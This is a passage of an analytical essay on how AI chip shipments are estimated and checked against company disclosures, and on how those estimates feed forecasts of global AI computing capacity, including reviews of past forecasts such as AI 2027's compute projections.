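Three weeks later, Epoch AI reported a bug in its Nvidia code. The code had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, so it had counted too few chips. Fixing the bug pushed the estimate of H100 and H200 shipments above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the cumulative count almost back to its earlier level.

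Raising the assumed prices in light of the chief executive's unit count was reasonable, because that count is better evidence than press reports of what an H100 cost. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that Nvidia's disclosures corroborate its Nvidia estimates, but this is only partly true for Hopper, since the modellers knew the disclosed count when they chose the price. A price assumption 5% lower would have added more than 200,000 chips to the estimate.

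The Blackwell comparison is a fairer test because Epoch AI reports no similar adjustment to Blackwell prices and left a 15% gap that a lower price would have closed.

Neither comparison tests the timing of sales, because Huang gave running totals. The model could have put 300,000 Blackwells in the wrong quarter and still produced the same total.

### Whether the checks are independent

Epoch AI calculates its component estimates from its chip counts, so they aren't a separate check on those counts, and any error in the sales figures carries over to the wafer figures. Agreement with an outside wafer count, such as JP Morgan's CoWoS figures, is therefore useful only if the bank reached its number in some other way, and JP Morgan doesn't publish its method.

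The 460,000 Blackwells missing from the model would have needed about 30,000 packaging wafers. Adding those to Epoch AI's figure of 377,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2025 would close up to 28% of the gap with UBS's higher figure. Huang's statement and UBS's wafer figure both suggest that the model undercounts Blackwells.

Commercial models are harder still to check. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* covers 22 vendors and more than 85 chip models. It combines two counts, one based on wafer starts, packaging bookings and memory production plans, and the other on actual shipments. This is a good design, but the public can't see how far apart the two counts were before SemiAnalysis reconciled them, which would be the most useful evidence of accuracy. SemiAnalysis sells the model to institutions separately from its newsletter.

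Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis's prices for GB200 racks, its counts of Huawei chips and its quarterly pattern for Trainium. If the two agreed about Huawei in 2025, this would therefore be one estimate appearing twice. TrendForce and the investment banks likewise publish results without the full calculation, so an outsider often can't tell whether two of them have spoken to the same supplier.

Outside estimates of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 shipments match its 2024 production almost perfectly, but the match may not mean much. Cambricon may have published its 2024 production a year before the report that Epoch AI used. If the analysts took their figure from that earlier disclosure, the match is not a test of their ability to estimate shipments.

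### Combining an estimate with a ceiling

An analyst who has both a revenue estimate and a supply ceiling shouldn't average them, because the ceiling only rules out values above it. In a Monte Carlo simulation the rule is simple. Draw a unit count from the revenue method and a ceiling from the range of capacity estimates, and keep the draw only if

floor ≤ units ≤ ceiling

The floor is any disclosed minimum, such as Amazon's "over 1.4 million" Trainium2 chips. The values that survive give the combined estimate.

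The rule discards draws above the packaging ceiling, so its effect depends on how close the ceiling is to the revenue estimate. For Nvidia's quarter to October 2025, the revenue estimate was 1.05 million packages. Epoch AI says its 90% intervals typically extend by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which gives a range of 0.70 to 1.58 million. The packaging ceiling was also 1.58 million, so the rule discards about 5% of the draws and lowers the median only to 1.03 million.

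In the first quarter of 2025, by contrast, Epoch AI's estimate for the four large designers was 99% of packaging capacity. With a range of the same width, the rule would discard almost half the draws and lower the median by about 15%. The median would then depend heavily on the capacity figure, and would be about 5% higher if true capacity were 10% higher.

Huang's Blackwell figure also passes this test for 2025 as a whole. Adding the missing 460,000 chips would raise the four designers' share of packaging from 87% to about 92%, and their share of HBM from about 90% to 95%. That would leave little spare HBM, and Epoch AI had already put the chance that its estimate of HBM demand exceeded supply in 2025 at about 5%. Estimated packaging capacity in the first quarter left no room for the missing chips, so TSMC either packaged most of them later or had more capacity than analysts thought.

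### Why ranges come out too narrow

Independent errors partly cancel when an analyst adds or averages estimates, but errors with a common cause do not. If four quarterly estimates of equal size each have an uncertainty of 30% and their errors are unrelated, the uncertainty of the annual total is 15%. If the errors all come from using the same wrong price, it is still 30%.

The same applies to averaging two analysts. If both estimates have the same uncertainty and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the uncertainty of the average is

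single uncertainty × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If two independent estimates are each uncertain by 30%, their average is uncertain by 21%. If the analysts rely mostly on the same sources and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is still uncertain by 28%, so the second estimate adds almost nothing.

Epoch AI estimated the GB300's price at $38,000 to $49,000, assuming that its premium over the GB200 was unrelated to the GB200's own price. If the two rose and fell together, the range would widen to $36,000 to $50,000.

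A larger problem is that the GB200 and GB300 prices both come from analysts' estimates of rack prices, minus a guess at the cost of networking. If that guess is wrong, both prices are wrong in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out when the two kinds of Blackwell are counted separately. This may have happened in 2025.

### The record so far

Some published counts can't be used to test accuracy because they cover a different range of chips. TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023*. Nvidia's compute revenue for roughly that year was $38.9 billion, or about $10,300 per GPU. That average is too low for a year dominated by the H100, so the count must include many cheaper cards.

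Company figures also need to be checked against revenue. Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA Has Sold Over Three Million Blackwell AI GPUs This Year*, based on Huang's March 2025 keynote, that Nvidia had shipped 3.6 million Blackwells to the four largest American cloud companies. But Blackwell revenue up to the end of April was about $35 billion. At $33,000 per package, that is about 1.1 million packages, or 2.1 million dies, for all customers, so the 3.6 million were probably orders.

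The table compares the remaining estimates with the best later figure. Ranges marked with an asterisk come from Epoch AI's price ranges alone, so they leave out uncertainty about revenue.

| Chips counted | Estimate | Range | Disclosed or derived figure | Error | Made before the disclosure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3M, Epoch AI | 3.8–4.9M* | 4M | +8% | No, and partly fitted to it |
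| Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54M, Epoch AI | 2.25–2.87M* | 3M | −15% | No |
| Blackwell, 2025 | 5M, LessWrong forecast | – | About 3.5M | +40% | Yes |
| Trainium2, to end of 2025 | 2.5M, Epoch AI | 1.3–2.7M (later model) | Over 1.4M | +79% | Yes |
| Trainium2 packaged in 2025 | 1.1M, Morgan Stanley | – | About 1.2M | −8% | Yes |

The third row comes from *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2024. Its 3.5 million comparison figure is Huang's three million, moved forward two months to match the calendar year. The post forecast too little revenue and too many chips. It put Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the fiscal year to January 2026 at $177 billion, against an actual $193.7 billion. It also forecast 6.5 to 7 million GPUs of all kinds in 2025. Together, these forecasts imply only $25,000 to $27,000 of revenue per GPU,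 including networking, which in effect prices Blackwells like Hoppers.

Estimates made before a disclosure were less accurate on average than those made after it. Morgan Stanley's estimate is the exception, but the figure it is compared with is partly a guess, because it depends on how many of Amazon's 1.4 million chips TSMC packaged in 2025.

Epoch AI correctly ranked the reliability of its estimates, saying it was most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Trainium. It is less clear that its intervals were wide enough. A typical interval, a factor of 1.5 either way, around 2.5 million Trainium2 chips would run from 1.7 to 3.8 million and miss the true figure. But five cases are too few to tell, because even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would miss at least once in five independent cases 41% of the time.

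The table has no disclosed count for TPUs because none exists. The only hint of how large the error might be is Epoch AI's January revision, which raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%.

Disclosures since then have added little. In April 2026 Amazon said that Trainium3 had "just started shipping at the start of 2026". That supports Epoch AI's decision to leave the chip out of its 2025 totals, even though Morgan Stanley had expected TSMC to package about 180,000 of them that year. For Rubin, Nvidia has disclosed revenue but no unit count, so nobody has yet been able to adjust the assumed price of $55,000 to match one. If Nvidia later discloses how many it shipped in the first quarter of sales, that price and the resulting estimate of 284,000 packages can be checked against the count.

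## Using shipment estimates to forecast computing capacity

To forecast computing capacity, an analyst needs the total power of the chips available today (the stock) and the rate at which it grows. Shipment estimates can supply both. The stock is a running total of deliveries in H100e, minus chips that owners have retired or not yet installed:

available stock = units delivered up to (date − installation delay) × H100e per unit − H100e retired

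### Building the stock

The table applies this to the end of September 2025, using the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026.

| Step | Change | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivered in 2022 | +0.28M H100e | 0.28M |
| Delivered in 2023 | +1.29M | 1.57M |
| Delivered in 2024 | +5.31M | 6.88M |
| Delivered January to September 2025 | +9.66M | 16.54M |
| Trainium2 corrected after Amazon's disclosure | −0.59M | 15.95M |
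| Every A100 and A800 retired | −0.32M | 15.63M |
| Last quarter's deliveries not yet installed | −3.70M | 11.93M |

The installation delay has a much larger effect than the other corrections. A delay of three months removes almost a quarter of the stock, because recent chips make up so much of it. The Trainium2 correction removes 875,000 chips but less than 4% of the computing power.

Retirements have been negligible because shipments grew so quickly. If sales grow by a constant factor g each year and chips last L years, retired chips make up a fraction 1/g^L of all chips ever sold. With sales growing 2.5 times a year and chips lasting four years, that is under 3%. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year and stayed there, the fraction would rise to about 20%, and a forecast that ignored retirements would be far too high.

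Four years may be too short a lifespan to assume for an AI chip. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that developers had used older generations of chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. But a chip too slow for that work can still run models for users, so its owner may keep using it much longer.

### Measuring the growth rate

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months (six to eight). In October it estimated growth of 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months, after growth of roughly six times in 2023. Epoch AI also found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

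Most of the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 comes from the choice of starting date. Epoch AI's method fits a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales, which assumes constant percentage growth. The table repeats this fit with the January data, from before the Trainium2 correction.

| Quarters included | Makers | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2022 to Q4 2025, with both incomplete end quarters | All | 3.4× |
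| Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | All | 3.9× |
| Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | Nvidia and Google | 3.6× |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | All | 2.7× |

The January data already showed growth of only 2.7 times a year for the period since 2024. The first two rows differ because the data for the last quarter of 2025 included only part of Nvidia's and Google's sales and none of AMD's, which lowers the end of the fitted line. Epoch AI doesn't mention excluding incomplete quarters when it describes its fit, so they may have lowered its figure of 3.3.

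Coverage also changed in 2024, when AMD, Huawei and Amazon enter the data, which looks like growth even where they had been selling chips earlier. Epoch AI says these makers accounted for less than 10% of production in the first quarter of 2024 and that the effect is probably minimal. In its table, however, they account for 25% of that quarter's H100e, or 18% without Trainium2. Dropping them lowers the fitted growth from 3.9 to 3.6 times a year, which is noticeable but well inside the interval.

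The interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times a year measures only how closely the quarters follow a straight line, and doesn't include the chance that prices for a whole generation of chips are wrong. It is still wide enough to matter for a forecast, because after two years the low end gives a 7-fold increase and the high end a 17-fold one.

Both of Epoch AI's growth rates are for quarterly sales, not for the total stock of computing power. Sales and the stock grow at the same rate only when growth has been steady for a long time. According to Epoch AI, new computing power in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, while the stock tripled. If sales now grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. Applying the sales rate to the stock would therefore give a forecast that is slightly too low.

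### Which errors distort a trend

Suppose the true shipments in a year are S and the estimate is S × (1 + b), where b is the bias. The measured growth between two years is then:

measured growth = true growth × (1 + later bias) ÷ (1 + earlier bias)

An analyst who undercounts chips by 15% every year will still measure the growth rate correctly, because the error cancels when one year's total is divided by another's. The estimated level of capacity will be too low, but at growth of 2.5 times a year, the forecast date for reaching any given level will be only about two months late.

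A bias that changes over time does not cancel out. If the estimates go from 10% too high to 15% too low while true growth is 3.3 times a year, the last term is 0.85 ÷ 1.10, or 0.77. The table shows the result for drifts of different lengths.

| Drift from +10% to −15% | Measured growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No drift | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Over one year | 2.55× | 8.9 months |
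| Over two years | 2.9× | 7.8 months |
| Over three years | 3.0× | 7.5 months |

Over three years, the same drift distorts estimated annual growth much less, because it multiplies the annual growth factor by the cube root of 0.77, or about 0.92. Estimating the trend from several years of data therefore reduces this error, but it adds another because growth was not steady.

The numbers in the example are close to real ones, since Epoch AI's model counted about 8% too many Hoppers and 15% too few Blackwells by October 2025. Nvidia's sales switched from Hopper to Blackwell within about a year. Excluding the H20, Nvidia's H100e grew 3.0 times between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 in the January estimates. True growth was about 3.8 times if the two errors applied equally to every quarter, but nobody knows whether they did.

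Errors in price tend to change the trend because analysts set prices by generation. The coding error that Epoch AI fixed in January 2026 had a similar effect, since it lowered Nvidia's counts only for 2024 and 2025. The TPU mix revision could also have changed the trend, since it moved the faster v6e to earlier quarters.

Rubin will probably cause the next drift in estimation error. Suppose its true price is $45,000 but analysts assume $55,000, while their assumed price of $43,000 for Blackwell is correct. The estimated total unit count would be 3.5% too low when Rubin is 20% of GPU revenue and 12.5% too low when it is 70%. If that change took a year, the estimated growth factor for units would be about 9% too low. The error in H100e would be larger because a Rubin is faster than a Blackwell.

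### Indicators of future supply

A fitted trend assumes that the future will resemble the past few years. Factory plans, purchase contracts, revenue guidance and customers' budgets offer some evidence about whether it will.

Forecasters can also use factory plans. TrendForce expects packaging capacity to grow 83% by the end of 2027. To convert that growth into computing power, forecasters also need the computing power per wafer, which rose from 28 H100e for the H100 to about 40 for Blackwell. If the next generation brought another 43% gain, additions to computing capacity could grow 2.6-fold.

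A forecast based on memory is very different, because TrendForce expects Samsung's and SK hynix's stacking capacity to grow by only 42%. If each H100e continued to need as much memory as in a B300, about 115 gigabytes, computing power could also grow by at most 42%. If designers used a third less memory per chip, as with eight-layer stacks, computing power could grow to 2.1 times its starting level. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how much memory designers give each chip. Neither calculation allows for CPUs that use the same packaging lines, or for chips that buyers can't run because they lack power.

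Nvidia's purchase commitments reached $390 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia expects to spend $69 billion of this in the rest of its fiscal year, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion after that.

The $203 billion fits Nvidia's revenue forecast well. If Nvidia meets its guidance for the January quarter, revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $420 billion, and the growth of about 75% it expects in fiscal 2028 would bring that to roughly $740 billion. At a gross margin of 72% to 73%, those sales would cost Nvidia around $203 billion. Nvidia has thus already ordered about as much as its forecast requires, although some of what it buys in fiscal 2028 will go into chips it sells the year after. The match is not independent evidence, because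 the same managers placed the orders and made the forecast.

Nvidia's purchase commitments are a poor measure of chip growth. They more than tripled in six months, mostly because Nvidia signed longer contracts and, in the latest quarter, multiyear agreements for memory. They are also measured in dollars, so they rise with memory prices, and they do not show whether customers will have buildings ready for the chips.

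Revenue guidance has the same weakness about prices. With the price increases of 4% to 14% estimated from Nvidia's margin forecasts, 75% more revenue would mean 54% to 68% more chips of the same kind. Computing power could grow much faster than that if newer chips provide more computing per dollar. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was also up 75% on the year, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as many H100e in 2025 as in 2024. The difference came from Blackwell chips, since an H100e cost about $28,000 as a Hopper and $17,000 as a Blackwell B300. Unless Rubin lowers the price of computing as much, the same revenue growth will add less computing power. In the wider chip industry, by contrast, prices rose much faster than volume in 2025. Deloitte, a consulting firm, put revenue growth at 22% and growth in silicon-wafer shipments at only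 5.4%.

Hyperscalers' capital spending allows the longest-range forecasts but is the hardest indicator to convert into chip counts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that this spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, growing about 1.6 times a year. Computing power grew at about twice that rate. The companies don't publish how much of their spending goes to AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of Microsoft's and Meta's spending rose to about 30% in 2024. It says Amazon's and Google's totals are harder to interpret because Amazon builds warehouses and Google buys TPUs.

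Hyperscalers may also run short of cash to keep increasing their spending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that their capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to spend more. Nvidia has begun to offer financial guarantees, which Tom's Hardware reports total up to $118 billion, including $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio for OpenAI. A forecast based on orders now depends partly on whether such projects can meet their financial obligations.

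### Power and data-centre space

None of these indicators measures the supply of electricity or buildings. The 1.78 million packages in the central estimate for Nvidia's October 2026 quarter need about 4 gigawatts at about 2,260 watts each, even if every Rubin uses no more power than a B300. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 4.8 to 5.6 gigawatts. By comparison, Huawei's Horinger campus has about 0.17 gigawatts.

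A shortage of data centre space would not appear in shipment data at first, because buyers would take delivery and store the chips, lengthening the delay between delivery and use. A constant delay, like a constant bias, does not affect the growth rate. But if the delay grew from three months to six over a year in which deliveries grew 2.5 times, installed capacity would grow only 2.0 times. Comparing shipments with the capacity of known data centres could reveal this, but uncertainty about how many chips are in untracked data centres would probably hide a delay of a few months.

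Shipments might fall later if buyers with full warehouses cut their orders. Forecasts that extend the shipment trend would miss the decline, because sales would have stayed strong until just before it.

### How past forecasts turned out

The table compares some earlier forecasts with what happened. Several outcomes are themselves estimates, so small errors mean little. A positive error means the forecast was too high.

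| Forecast | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's purchases of Hoppers in 2024 | January 2024 | 340,000 | 224,000 (Omdia) | +52% |
| Intel's Gaudi3 sales in 2025 | Late 2024 | 200,000–250,000 | No count; $361M written off | Too high |
| Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin packages by the end of 2026 | October 2025 | 10M | About 10M | Near zero |
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2024 (DIGITIMES) | 2023 | 20,000 | 35,000–40,000 | −47% |
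| CoWoS, end of 2025 (SEMI VISION) | End of 2024 | 65,000–75,000 | 65,000–80,000 | −3% |
| CoWoS, end of 2026 (SEMI VISION) | End of 2024 | 90,000–110,000 | 115,000–140,000 | −22% |
| World stock, end of 2025 (AI 2027) | April 2025 | 18M H100e | About 20M | −11% |
| World stock, end of 2026 (AI 2027) | April 2025 | 40M H100e | 47–55M (projected) | −15% to −27% |

Intel never published how many Gaudi3s it sold, so nobody can calculate the exact error in its target, but its $361 million write-off gives a rough idea. If a Gaudi3 cost about $2,900 to make, like an H20, the write-off would represent around 124,000 chips, at least half of the target. However, some of the inventory may have been parts or older chips, and Gaudi3's cost could be quite different.

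Meta's shortfall is less certain, because Omdia's figure of 224,000 is an estimate and Meta never said whether it met its goal. Epoch AI thinks Meta may have bought more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells in 2024 than planned. Buyers also change large orders after placing them. Customers delayed or cancelled some Blackwell orders because early racks had heating problems.

Nvidia's own forecast did much better. In October 2025 Huang expected to have shipped 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, or 10 million packages, by the end of 2026. Adding his figure of three million packages to the revenue method's estimates for the four quarters since gives about 8.8 million by late October 2026. At the weekly rate implied by Nvidia's guidance, the rest of the year adds about 1.3 million, for a total of about 10.1 million. The revenue method is not precise enough to expect such close agreement, since Blackwell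 prices 8% lower would add about half a million packages. Nvidia had a large advantage over outsiders because it could see its customers' orders and its suppliers' schedules.

The CoWoS forecasts were accurate a year ahead and too low beyond that. They don't seem to have improved much, since most current estimates for the end of 2026 are 30% to 60% above DIGITIMES's 2025 estimate. These forecasts were all made while demand kept exceeding expectations. If demand fell, the same method could produce forecasts that were too high.

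AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied a widely read scenario about rapid progress in AI, projected a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027. The 2025 figure was close, partly because the forecast overestimated the 2024 stock and underestimated the growth that followed. It assumed 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's data give about 6.75 million after the Trainium2 correction. Some of that difference may be chips that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as those sold before 2022. The forecast then expected the stock to grow to 2.1 times its size during 2025, but the stock tripled.

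The forecast of 40 million H100e for the end of 2026 looks too low. If sales of computing power grew 2.0 to 2.5 times in 2026, the stock would reach 47 to 55 million H100e. At current growth rates, the world would then reach 40 million two to four months earlier than forecast. An error of that size is unimportant for estimating roughly when capacity will pass some threshold, but it may matter for planning power plants.

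The scenario forecast computing power well, but its electricity forecast was further off. In the scenario, AI data centres need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that the chips alone could draw more than 10 gigawatts, and Epoch AI says a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. That implies a total of over 20 gigawatts, though some of the chips were not yet running.

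A simple extrapolation would have been less accurate than AI 2027's forecast. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 each year since 2019. Applying that rate to the stock at the end of 2024 gives 15.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is about 23% too low.

### Where the method has been informative

Shipment estimates have been most useful for forecasting the world's total computing power two or three quarters ahead. Chips already in packaging and equipment on order determine most of the supply in that time. AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2025, made about nine months ahead, was within roughly 11%, and SEMI VISION's packaging forecast was about as accurate a year ahead.

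For forecasts around two years ahead, the errors in the table range from 15% to almost 50%, and nearly all are in the same direction. A forecaster can still use such an estimate to tell a doubling from a tenfold increase, but not to tell growth of 2.5 times a year from 3.3 times a year, even though those rates produce results that differ by a factor of 1.7 after two years and 2.3 after three. Beyond that, memory contracts, electricity and the buyers' finances probably matter more than anything in the shipment record.

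Forecasts for single chips have been much worse. The LessWrong forecast for Blackwell was 40% too high for the following year, and Intel missed its target for Gaudi3 because the chip failed to sell. When a new generation arrives a quarter late, the forecast of its units is badly wrong, but the annual total changes much less because the maker usually sells more of the old chip in the meantime.

The world total is also a poor guide to any one company's capacity. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry as a whole in 2025, and Anthropic's probably grew faster still. A forecast that applied the world's growth rate to a leading laboratory would have been too low within a year. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, so a laboratory that started the year with 1% of it and quadrupled its own would have ended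 with 1.3%.
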